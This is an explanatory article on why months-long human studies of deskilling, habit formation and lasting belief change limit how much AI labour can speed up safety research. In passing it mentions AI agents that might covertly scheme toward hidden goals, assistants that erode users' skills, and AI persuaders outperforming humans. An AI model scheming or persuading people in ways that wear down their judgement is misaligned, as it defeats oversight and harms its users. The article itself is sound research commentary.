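# The time taken by long human studies as a limit on automated AI safety research

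## What is the claim that human studies limit automated safety research?

AI systems now do part of the research on making AI safe, and leading AI developers have proposed giving them much more of it. Many of the experiments run entirely on computers, and extra labour can speed them up. Others study how months or years of using AI affect people, such as whether a year of working with AI help makes a doctor worse at the job without it. The claim that human studies limit automated safety research is that such questions take months of real time to answer, however many human or AI researchers work on them.

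The most dependable way to answer the question about the doctor is a randomised trial, a study that assigns the treatment by chance. Researchers would recruit several hundred doctors and test how well each one diagnoses without AI. A randomly chosen half would then work with the AI system for a year while the rest worked as before, and at the end all of them would retake the test without AI. Because the groups were assigned by chance, the AI system would probably be the cause of a clear difference between them. This trial is also a longitudinal study, one that measures the same people repeatedly over weeks, months or years. The year of use is its exposure period. To learn whether a loss of skill lasted after the doctors stopped using the system, the researchers would need a follow-up, a later measurement made after the exposure period.

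Suppose a million AI researchers took over the project, each as able as a good human scientist and no faster. In one week they would do about 19,000 years of work. They could write the protocol, build the tests, rehearse the analysis on invented data and draft a paper for every possible result, but the doctors would have used the system for only seven days. Recruiting more doctors would not help. Fifty-two doctors using the system for a week each would add up to a year of use, but none of them would have had a year in which their skills could decline. The study is limited by wall-clock time, meaning time that passes on the calendar, rather than by hours of labour or computing.

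The million researchers could save time by testing doctors who have already used AI for a year. But most of these doctors never took the test beforehand, and they or their hospitals chose to adopt AI, so a poor score might reflect the sort of doctor or hospital that adopts AI early. Evidence from workplaces does show that the question is serious. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual erosion of expertise. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* mentions a study in which clinicians detected fewer tumours during colonoscopy after several months of AI assistance.

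### Slow changes in people as a safety matter

The doctor's case is an example of deskilling, the loss of a skill through relying on AI to exercise it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes deskilling from overreliance, which is a failure of judgement in a particular instance, such as accepting a wrong answer. Deskilling builds up over extended use, so it takes longer to observe than overreliance, which an experimenter can detect in an afternoon. According to the same paper, some deskilling hardly matters. People who lose speed at mental arithmetic because they have calculators, for example, have replaced a narrow skill with a very reliable tool, usually with little at stake.

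Lasting belief change occurs when an AI system changes what a person thinks and the change is still there weeks or months later. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, worry more about gradual persuasion over many sessions, which is harder to detect, than about a single manipulative conversation, which researchers already test for. Dependence is a continued or growing desire to use a system, out of proportion to the benefit or enjoyment it brings. It is distinct from loss of skill, since either can occur without the other.

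Deskilling is not obviously an AI safety problem, because the field has mostly focused on abrupt disasters. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) argues that deskilling is an overlooked case of misalignment, the mismatch between what training rewards an AI system for and what its users need, because a system optimised for immediate helpfulness may wear down the long-term abilities of the people it helps. Denton and colleagues link deskilling more closely to the field's older concerns. They note that people need expertise to check an AI system's work, and that heavy use may erode this expertise. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the system's mistakes has a safety problem if the doctors are getting worse at it.

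### The argument step by step

In automated safety research, AI systems do most of the work of planning, running and analysing studies on how to make AI systems safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches a programme of this kind. Copies of the current AI agent work alongside human researchers on ways to align the next agent, and the programme produces an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the new agent joins the workforce and helps to assess its own successor. Capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, can use the same AI labour.

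With those terms in place, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some questions in AI safety are about slow change in people.
2. Researchers can observe slow change only as it happens.
3. AI labour does not make it happen any sooner.
4. Capabilities experiments involve no comparable wait.
5. Therefore automation speeds up capabilities research more than it speeds up this part of safety research, and the gap between the two widens.

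Automation speeds up a project less when more of the project's time is spent waiting. Suppose a project needs *L* months of labour and *W* months of waiting that labour cannot shorten, and the two cannot overlap. If automation makes the labour *s* times faster, the project takes *L*/*s* + *W* months. As an invented example, compare a human study that needs 6 months of labour and 12 of waiting with a capabilities project that needs 17 months of labour and 1 of waiting. Both take 18 months without automation. If labour becomes ten times faster, the study takes 12.6 months and the capabilities project takes 2.7. The study is then 1.4 times faster and the capabilities project 6.7 times faster, so more than four capabilities projects can be done one after another in the time of one study. Even with unlimited labour, the study would take 12 months and the capabilities project 1.

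The human study did get faster in this example, and the argument is compatible with automation helping research on people. The argument's conclusion is about relative speed, and it covers only the safety questions that premise 1 picks out. Relative speed matters because new systems reach the public while the studies are still running. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to make them.

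### Which premises are in dispute

Few people would deny premise 1, since it covers only "some" questions. They disagree about how many such questions there are and how important they are. The programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe aims to estimate whether an AI agent is scheming, which doesn't require following a group of users for a year. Someone who thinks scheming is nearly the whole safety problem can therefore accept the whole argument and conclude that it concerns a side issue. The automated work done so far has also dealt with problems that don't need long human studies. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools.

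Premise 2 is empirical, and the evidence for it is mixed. Most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, and *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that such studies cannot establish whether an effect persists. Mitchell and colleagues define longitudinal effects as those that become more pronounced, or only appear, with continued use. They give an example in which the timing of a user's remarks matters even though the amount of text is about the same. A user who alludes to mental health troubles ten times in one conversation may just be curious, but the same ten remarks made once a week for ten weeks may indicate a higher risk.

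One objection to the claim is that language models could simulate users over many sessions. Mitchell and colleagues see a use for this, particularly where an experiment would expose real people to harm, but they report that simulated users drift into unrealistic behaviour over long periods and cannot reveal risks that are absent from the models' training data. Another objection is that researchers might be able to rely on early signs. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that participants' sense of closeness to a model and their willingness to tell it things both rose from session to session, and suggests that repeated measurement can detect such shifts before they settle into stable patterns. If an early shift reliably predicted the later state, researchers could stop sooner, but someone would first have to run a long study to establish that it does.

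Premise 3 is close to true by definition once the exposure period is fixed, because a year of use takes a year. But the period need not be a year, and how long it must be is an empirical question. The trials Mitchell and colleagues give as examples lasted between three and twelve weeks. If twelve weeks were enough to reveal the harms that matter, the wait would be about a quarter as long as in the doctor's case.

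Premise 4 is the most openly contested. Bowkis and colleagues describe capabilities research as a tight loop in which researchers train a model, score it against a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. But the five AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) thought that computing for experiments would probably hold progress back even with a 900-fold increase in labour. A compute-bound experiment, whose duration depends on the computing it needs rather than on labour, has its own *W* in the formula above. The gap widens only if waiting makes up a larger share of the human study than of the capabilities project, so the premise depends on what counts as "comparable".

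### Where the argument comes from

The argument in this form is assembled from several pieces of work, most of them about something else. It responds to a hope that Jan Leike described when he was head of alignment at OpenAI. In an interview quoted in *Could we automate AI alignment research*, he spoke of automated researchers that would do thousands of years' worth of work every week, which he wanted in order to keep up with a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. Joe Carlsmith describes the alternative in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, where vast numbers of AI systems push capabilities forward while slow humans hold safety research back. The slow humans in that scenario are researchers, whom AI labour can replace, but it cannot replace the participants in a longitudinal study without changing the subject of the study.

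The general idea that something other than intelligence will set the pace is best known from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei borrows from economics the idea that an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. He asks which factors complement intelligence and "become limiting factors when intelligence is very high", and lists the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity (some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict), constraints from humans such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. The first two bear most directly on the doctors. Amodei writes that experiments on humans often take years, and that studies of long-term outcomes can take decades.

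Amodei is writing about biology and other fields, not safety research, and his essay is optimistic overall. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical about fitting 100 years into one, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times. In a footnote, he describes almost exactly the problem of slow human studies, which is that AI might help to double the human lifespan within a decade but nobody would be able to tell by then.

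The essay also offers points against the claim. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a huge study. Trials go faster when a treatment works very well, as with the mRNA COVID vaccines, which were approved in nine months. By the same reasoning, a study should detect a severe loss of skill much sooner than a slight one. Amodei also expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around the other limiting factors over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), thinks human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints are more restrictive than Amodei supposes, and so expects slower progress.

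In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn warns that some AI safety work might see "only very little speedup" from AI. His examples are improvements to physical security, which can take months or years, and changes in human norms and behaviour. A longitudinal study gathers information rather than building or changing something, but the obstacle to speeding it up is much the same.

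The distinction between work that more people can speed up and work that they cannot comes from a 2022 toy model by the alignment researcher Nate Soares. In the model, aligning a highly capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into 180 chunks of five years each, which different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them faster. The four can run side by side, so the whole project takes at least 25 years.

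Forty people are enough to finish in the minimum time of 25 years. Four of them take the long chunks, and the other 36 complete five short chunks each. Adding more people would not make the project finish sooner, because the long chunks are its critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, which determines the earliest possible finish. Soares concluded that if dangerous AI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if that work also completes all 900 years of the parallel research, because 24 years are too few for the long chunks.

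The serial work Soares had in mind was theory, in which a researcher may need years to find the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He counted observing how existing AI systems behave among the work that is easier to divide between people. A longitudinal study can follow a thousand participants in parallel, but each of them has to live through the whole year, which makes it a stricter case than the one in the toy model. An AI system that was good enough at theory and thought 30 times faster than a person could get through 25 years of thinking in ten months, but it could not shorten the year that a doctor spends in a study. The wait also repeats if a second trial has to test a remedy for the harm that the first one found. Researchers call the number of such dependent steps serial depth.

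Safety research may trail capabilities research for reasons unrelated to the length of human studies, and these are easy to confuse with the argument about study length. Bowkis and colleagues see the problem as one of checking, because researchers cannot safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious damage and watch what it does. They rely instead on indirect measures and may misjudge what those measures mean. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the main obstacle is structural barriers and a lack of institutional capacity. Better oversight or better institutions might remove either obstacle without changing how long a study's exposure period lasts.

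The case for human experiments in AI safety predates the claim that they limit automated research. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) examined debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue over a question and a human judge picks the winner. Whether debate leads to true answers depends on how well people judge, which only experiments on people can settle. AI systems of the time could not debate in ordinary language, so the paper proposed using human debaters instead. Its concern was that immature machine learning was delaying the study of people, the reverse of the delay discussed here.

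Irving and Askell note that people are slow and expensive relative to computers on many tasks, but the data collection they foresaw was millions or tens of millions of short interactions with thousands or tens of thousands of participants. Such work parallelises well, since twice as many judges can finish it in about half the time. They advised starting early, because there would still be time to try another method if one failed with human judges, and because most of what researchers learned about people would stay useful as the technology changed: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." That assumption is reasonable for how people weigh arguments, but less safe for deskilling, where researchers are studying the change in the human, which may depend on which AI system the doctor spent the year with.

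## Which parts of a long human study can AI labour shorten?

AI labour can greatly shorten the planning and analysis of a long human study. It can somewhat shorten the ethics review and recruitment, but it can take almost no time out of the months that participants spend in the study. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues write in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that large studies of how far AI helps people do harm can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models advance from week to week.

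### What sets the length of each stage

Designing a study is desk work. Researchers choose the question, the tests and the number of participants, and then preregister the study, which means filing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before they see any results. For trials of AI systems, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines on matters such as fixing the model version that participants will use and watching for people in the comparison group who use AI anyway. Within a day, an AI system could draft a plan that covers all of this.

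Agreeing on a study's plan with reviewers can take much longer than writing it. In *The Shape of Habits*, De Wit, Bieleke and colleagues planned to repeat an influential 12-week study of habit formation with 800 people in Amsterdam, Cambridge, Konstanz and Helsinki, and they submitted the plan for peer review before analysing any data. Dienes (2023) accepted it in *How much practice is needed before daily actions are performed* on 17 January 2023, nearly eight months (236 days) after the team had posted it. There were four rounds of comments, and the plan was with Dienes and the reviewers for about 61 days. For the other 175, the team had comments it had not yet answered. The longest of these gaps was 100 days, from late July to early November, and the team was presumably busy with other things for most of it. An AI system could have answered each round on the day it arrived, which would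 have cut the process from nearly eight months to about two.

Researchers cannot enrol anyone in a study until an ethics committee agrees that it will treat participants acceptably. De Wit and colleagues needed approval from a committee in each of their four cities. AI can write the application and anticipate objections, but researchers do not control when the committee meets. Universities could shorten ethics review by holding more meetings or by letting one approval count at every site, and neither change requires much research labour.

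Recruitment depends on how many suitable people exist and how willing they are. The original habit study recruited its 96 volunteers by emailing university students and offering £30 for taking part. De Wit and colleagues wanted 200 people in each city and offered €50. An AI system can write the advertisements, screen the applicants and answer questions at any hour, so recruitment should take less time when the participants are students or internet users. Far fewer people are eligible for a trial of cancer specialists, and their hospitals may also have to agree.

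The exposure period and the follow-up last as long as the plan requires. They involve labour, sometimes a lot. De Wit and colleagues scheduled three video meetings with each participant, or 2,400 meetings for 800 people. AI interviewers could hold them all, which would make the study cheaper but no shorter, because the meetings take place during the 12 weeks. Extra contact may also change what the researchers are measuring. One reviewer of the plan wondered whether the results would be the same without a daily questionnaire reminding people of their new habit.

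Analysis is again mostly labour. If researchers have specified the analysis in advance, an AI system can run it within minutes of the last measurement and draft the paper the same day. Some of the time saved should probably go into checking for errors. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share their data and code. AI systems can do much of this checking too.

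Some stages can overlap, which saves calendar time without any AI. Peer review of the habit plan ran alongside data collection. By the time Dienes accepted the plan, some of the data already existed, and the team had certified that nobody had looked at it. Ethics review must finish before exposure begins, so any delay in it delays the study.

### A 44-week example

The formula for a project that mixes waiting with labour *L*, sped up *s* times, applies here too. With *F* for all the time that labour cannot touch, the length of the study is

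*T* = *F* + *L*/*s*

A hypothetical study takes 44 weeks: 4 for design, 6 for ethics review, 3 for recruitment, 12 for exposure, 12 for follow-up and 7 for analysis. Design and analysis are the labour, so *L* is 11 weeks and *F*, the remaining time, is 33. If AI makes design and analysis ten times faster, the study takes 33 + 1.1 = 34.1 weeks.

| Stages | No AI | Design and analysis 10 times faster | Ethics and recruitment also cut | Floor |
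|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and analysis | 11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Ethics review and recruitment | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Exposure and follow-up | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Total weeks | 44 | 34.1 | 27.1 | 24 |
| Times faster | 1 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 1.83 |

A tenfold speed-up in labour makes the whole study only 1.29 times as fast. Raising the labour speed-up, *s*, from ten to infinity would save only another 1.1 weeks. Persuading universities to speed up ethics review and recruitment would then help far more, saving 7 weeks if the two stages together fell from 9 weeks to 2. The study cannot take less than 24 weeks, because participants need that time for exposure and follow-up.

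These results depend heavily on the length of the exposure. A study with the same paperwork but a single afternoon session and no follow-up would take about 20 weeks without AI and a little over 3 with all the savings, which is more than six times faster. With a year of exposure and no follow-up, the study would shrink from 72 weeks to about 55, which is 1.3 times faster. So automation could greatly shorten the one-session studies that make up most of the research on AI-assisted decisions, but it would do little to speed up a trial that follows doctors for a year.

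### Many studies at once, or one after another

Latency is the time from the start of a study to its result, and throughput is the number of results a research programme produces in a given period. AI labour can raise throughput enormously while barely changing latency. In the example, a study takes at least 24 weeks. If enough participants are available, fifty studies can run side by side and all finish in that time, an average of about two results a week.

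Studies that depend on one another cannot run at the same time. Suppose one trial finds that doctors lose skill after using an AI system, a second tests which way of using it causes the loss, and a third tests a remedy for that kind of use. Each trial needs the result of the one before, so the three take at least 72 weeks, or nearly 17 months, however many other studies are running. If each trial takes 27.1 weeks, the total is about 81 weeks.

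Researchers could shorten a chain of three 24-week trials by running every trial they might need at once. If each of the first two trials has three possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next trial, they would run 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 trials and finish in 24 weeks instead of 72. Ten of the trials would be wasted. AI could write thirteen protocols almost as easily as three, but finding and paying participants would be a bigger obstacle. At €50 each, 800 people cost €40,000, so thirteen trials of that size would cost €520,000, and doctors would expect much more than €50. Researchers would also have to list the possible outcomes in advance, which is harder when they understand the problem poorly.

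### Why more participants do not replace more time

Adding participants makes an estimate more precise. The original habit study based its main result on only 39 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the median ran from the 13th to the 27th of their ranked values, about 36% of the data. De Wit and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of people to 78 would narrow the interval to about 24% of the data, but all 78 would still have to spend 12 weeks forming a habit.

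Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *SPHERE* that short evaluations of AI systems are open to the novelty effect, in which people react to a tool differently because it is new. Long evaluations avoid this problem but are slow and expensive, and many participants drop out. Among 30 papers that tested systems on practical tasks, Ma and colleagues found only two that had put the system into real use, one for three days and the other for more than six months.

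The clearest account of what a short study misses comes from Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They consider people who make a series of decisions, such as doctors diagnosing one patient after another, with or without a recommendation from an algorithm. At a given time *t*, write *Y*(*p*, *n*) for the average outcome. Here *p* is 1 if the doctors had AI advice on every earlier case and 0 if they had it on none, and *n* is 1 if they have it on the present case and 0 if they do not. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which in this simplified notation are:

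| Effect at time *t* | Definition | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Global | *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) | Doctors who have always had advice with doctors who never have |
| Immediate | *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0) | Doctors getting advice for the first time with doctors who never have |
| Habituation | *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1) | Doctors used to advice with doctors getting it for the first time |
| Skilling | *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0) | Doctors who have just lost advice with doctors who never had it |

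The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect, because *Y*(0,1) cancels:

[*Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0)] + [*Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1)] = *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0)

As an invented example, suppose that after twelve weeks, doctors who have never had advice get 70 cases in 100 right. Doctors getting advice for the first time get 80 right, those who have had it throughout get 77, and those who have just lost it get 66. The immediate effect is +10 and the habituation effect is −3, so the global effect is +7. The skilling effect is −4. A hospital that measured only the global effect would correctly conclude that the system helps, but would miss that the benefit is shrinking and that its doctors have become worse at working alone.

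Wang and Baiocchi use "deskilling" to mean a negative skilling effect. A negative habituation effect is harder to interpret, because doctors may have come to accept the advice too readily, or may have grown tired of it and started to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out which. If there is an immediate harm that later fades, the doctors may simply have needed practice with the tool, and a short trial would have led researchers to reject it too early.

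Doctors have no history with the algorithm at their first case, so the habituation effect is zero by definition, and they have had no earlier advice that could be withdrawn to measure a skilling effect. A trial of first cases can therefore estimate only the immediate effect, however many doctors take part. To estimate the skilling effect at week twelve, researchers need doctors who have had advice for the preceding weeks.

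Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial called a stepped double wedge design, which can measure all four effects. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups. One group has advice throughout and one never has it. Some groups begin without advice and get it at different times, and the rest begin with advice and lose it at different times. With five weekly measurements there are ten groups, including four that gain advice and four that lose it.

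In week three of such a trial, the always group and the groups that will stop in weeks four and five have had advice every week so far. The never group and the groups that will start in weeks four and five have not had any. The difference between these two sets of people is the global effect. Comparing the group that starts in week three with the people who have never had advice gives the immediate effect, and comparing it with the people who have always had advice gives the habituation effect. Comparing the group that stops in week three with the people who have never had advice gives the skilling effect. Researchers can repeat these comparisons each week to see how the effects develop.

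The design uses more people to learn more from the same weeks. It is less efficient than a simple two-group trial for measuring only the global effect, because fewer participants contribute to that comparison as the weeks pass. But it may save some time on follow-up. Groups that lose advice early stay without it until the end, so in a 12-week trial, people who lose it after six weeks could show whether a lost skill comes back over the next six. Following people for 12 weeks after a 12-week exposure would still take 24 weeks.

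A more efficient design is to randomise each case, so that the same doctor has advice on some patients and not on others. But Wang and Baiocchi show that earlier advice can distort this comparison. By the tenth case, a doctor has probably had advice on about half of the previous nine, so the cases without advice do not show how someone who had never seen the algorithm would do. If outcomes steadily improve or worsen with exposure, the standard estimate of the global effect is biased, and adding doctors makes it more precise without removing the bias. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 (18.6%) took changing behaviour into account.

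Wang and Baiocchi's framework assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and recommends a single action. They expect the same ideas to apply to the many language models that don't fit these assumptions. If a company updates its chatbot in week six, researchers can no longer tell a change in the users from a change in the chatbot.

### Why habits and skills change slowly

Someone who consults an AI system without first deciding to do so has formed a habit, and habits take time. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, ran the study that de Wit and colleagues set out to repeat. Their 96 volunteers each chose a healthy action, such as eating fruit with lunch, and tried to do it every day for 84 days. They regularly rated how automatic it felt. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

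*y* = *a* − *b*e^(−*cx*)

Here *y* is automaticity on day *x*, *a* is the plateau the person eventually reaches, *b* is the distance from the starting point to the plateau, and *c* is the speed of the climb. The curve fitted 39 people well. They took a median of 66 days to reach 95% of their plateau. The middle half took between 39 and 102 days, and the full range was 18 to 254 days. Any figure above 84 days is a projection, because the study had ended by then.

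The curve is steepest at the start. At the median speed (*c* = 0.042), a person completes about a quarter of the total rise in the first week and 69% in four weeks, so a study could detect that a habit was forming long before it had fully formed. But the slowest person in the group (*c* = 0.010) would have completed only about a quarter of the rise after four weeks and 57% by day 84. A short study would therefore miss the people most at risk from AI if they are slow to form habits.

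Sixty-six days may also be too low an estimate for the volunteers as a whole. Lally and colleagues thought that some of the people whose ratings did not fit the curve were probably slower, and that their ratings would have levelled off if the study had continued. Exercise habits took a median of 91 days, compared with 59 for drinking and 65 for eating, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

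*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants. Only four reported how long a habit took to form. Two gave medians, of 59 days and 66 days (the latter from Lally and colleagues). Another study found averages of 106 days for morning stretching and 154 for evening stretching. Individual times across the studies ranged from 4 to 335 days. The evidence is not strong, since Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias. It also concerns habits that take some effort. Asking a chatbot is easier than stretching every evening and usually brings an immediate benefit, so the habit of asking one may form faster.

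Skills fade slowly too. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, researchers retested beginners a year after they had learned to stitch under a microscope. The beginners had kept about 76% of their gain in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their gain in quality. These retained shares (the fractions of an immediate effect still present at follow-up) are rough estimates, and the plausible range for errors ran from 25% to 92%.

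Some skills fade faster than others. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports declines four to six months after training for emergency airway management and defibrillation, six to eight months for keyhole surgery, and more than a year for inserting dialysis catheters. The shortest time reported in *Surgery and technical skill decay* is 11 weeks, for medical students learning the harder keyhole techniques. Some of this variation may come from when researchers chose to test. Most of the articles in *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* gave no reason for the timing of their follow-up, and a first retest at six months cannot show whether the skill had already declined by three months.

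The 12-week exposure in the example looks short for measuring deskilling, because it would only just cover the fastest decline in these reviews. The reviews also draw mostly on beginners who had stopped practising. An experienced doctor who works with AI still practises part of the job, and would probably lose skill more slowly. Researchers might see a decline sooner if AI harmed performance other than through lack of practice, for instance by making doctors less willing to persist with a hard case.

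Forgetting raises a similar problem for studies of what people learn or come to believe. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory of nonsense syllables and found that most of his forgetting happened early and the rest much more slowly. A test the next day is therefore a poor guide to how much will remain after three months, unless researchers already know how the rate of forgetting changes over time for that kind of material.

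### Could heavier use shorten the exposure?

If a habit depends on the number of repetitions rather than the number of days, researchers could shorten a study by fitting more repetitions into each day. Using an AI system for an hour a day over twelve weeks takes 84 hours, which would fit into ten and a half eight-hour working days. This would help only where ordinary use is light, since a doctor who already has AI advice on every case, for example, has no room to use it more.

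Some evidence supports measuring habit formation in repetitions rather than days. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023) reports that people typically take months to form a habit of going to the gym, while hospital staff take weeks to form a habit of washing their hands. The Chen Institute's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits* gives averages of about six months for the gym and a few weeks for handwashing. Hospital staff can wash their hands many times a shift, while few people go to the gym more than once a day, but the activities also differ in other ways, including the effort they take. In *Self-Efficacy in Habit Building*, the number of repetitions predicted how automatic an action became, and pauses between them had no influence. The experiment in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* produced strong habits in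 three weeks, and a longer learning period made no detectable difference.

Less encouragingly, *(How) Does Affect Influence the Formation of Habits in Exercise?* found that people who attended an exercise class more often did not find it significantly more automatic later, though attendance averaged only seven classes, which may be too few to tell. In another study, stretching took an average of 48 days longer to become a habit in the evening than in the morning, although both groups stretched once a day.

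A stronger reason for caution is that people remember material for longer when they spread their learning over several sessions than when they cram the same amount into one, which psychologists call the spacing effect. Someone who discussed a topic with a chatbot for 84 hours in two weeks might therefore retain less of it three months later than someone who spread the same hours over twelve weeks. A compressed study could make the effects of AI look shorter-lived than they are in ordinary life. Participants might also tire of the system, which would cause a different error.

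Loss of skill through disuse is harder still to compress. Researchers can ask people to practise more each day, but they cannot intensify disuse once people have stopped practising altogether. Follow-up has the same problem, because participants are no longer using the system. If three weeks of heavy use could replace twelve weeks of ordinary use, the floor in the 44-week example would fall from 24 weeks to 15, and 12 of those would be follow-up. To shorten follow-up, researchers would need a surrogate outcome, something they can measure early that predicts the later result.

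## How long do beliefs changed by AI stay changed?

If beliefs changed by AI faded at a known rate, researchers could test people a week or two after a conversation and calculate how much of the change would be left a year later. The follow-ups so far, done two weeks to ten months later, do not fit a single rate. Close to 100% of the change remained in two of them, about 40% in another and 14% in the longest.

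### From two weeks to two months

Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) tested whether a 12-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could increase it. 400 American adults were randomly assigned to a conversation in which the model questioned them about the limits of their knowledge, or to a control conversation of similar length about health care, pets or firefighters. Everyone answered the same six questions before the conversation, just after it and 14 days later. Just after the conversation, scores on a seven-point scale had risen 0.187 points more in the humility group than in the control group, and the difference was the same two weeks later.

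The study was too small to confirm the apparent retained share of 100%. The 95% confidence interval for the change over the two weeks ran from about −0.09 to +0.09 points, so Mahjabin and Baten could have missed a loss of half the effect. The scores are also self-reported, and someone who has just spent 12 minutes discussing humility may claim more of it without being any more willing to change their mind.

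Changes in political opinions faded faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), UK adults chatted for an average of nine minutes with AI models that tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. A month later, the researchers followed up with people from the first of the three experiments, which had 29,560 participants. By then, 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained in a set of conversations covering ten issues, and 42% remained in a set covering a wider range of issues.

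By contrast, reductions in conspiracy beliefs largely lasted for two months. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory and answered that evidence for about eight minutes, while a control group talked to the model about something else. In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a 100-point scale. The team asked again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change at either point. The confidence interval for the two-month change ran from about −2.2 to +2.3 points, so the loss was probably no more than a seventh of the effect.

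Those figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which says that Costello and his co-authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 they updated the public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Its summary lists 2,044 believers with complete data, compared with 2,190 in the original article, but still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that remained two months later. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the article's results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks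 sound, although the exact numbers may change a little.

### Up to ten months

The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which set out to compare AI persuaders with members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. In three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. Most participants took part more than once, but never on the same issue twice within an experiment.

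The conversations began in October 2025. In September 2026 the team invited everyone back, and 2,782 of the 4,055 participants rated the same policies again after a wait of 5 to 10 months (median 10). For the conversations that these people rated twice, the AI systems had originally shifted opinion by 12.9 percentage points compared with the control group. At the follow-up, the shift was 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

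The retained share was thus 14% for AI and 5% for humans, but both figures are imprecise. If the immediate effects are taken as exact, the intervals run from 3% to 26% for AI and from 0% to 26% for humans. It is clearer that AI was still ahead, though its lead had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). A study that stopped on the first day would have ranked AI and humans correctly but greatly overstated the lasting difference between them.

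Such a small remaining effect is hard to detect. If only a quarter as many people had returned, about 700, the confidence interval would have been twice as wide, running from about −1 to 5 points, and the study could not have distinguished the AI systems' effect from zero. Long follow-ups therefore tend to need large samples.

In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again, and neither effect was detectable. The gap between the AI and fundraiser groups, originally 15 pence, was now 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

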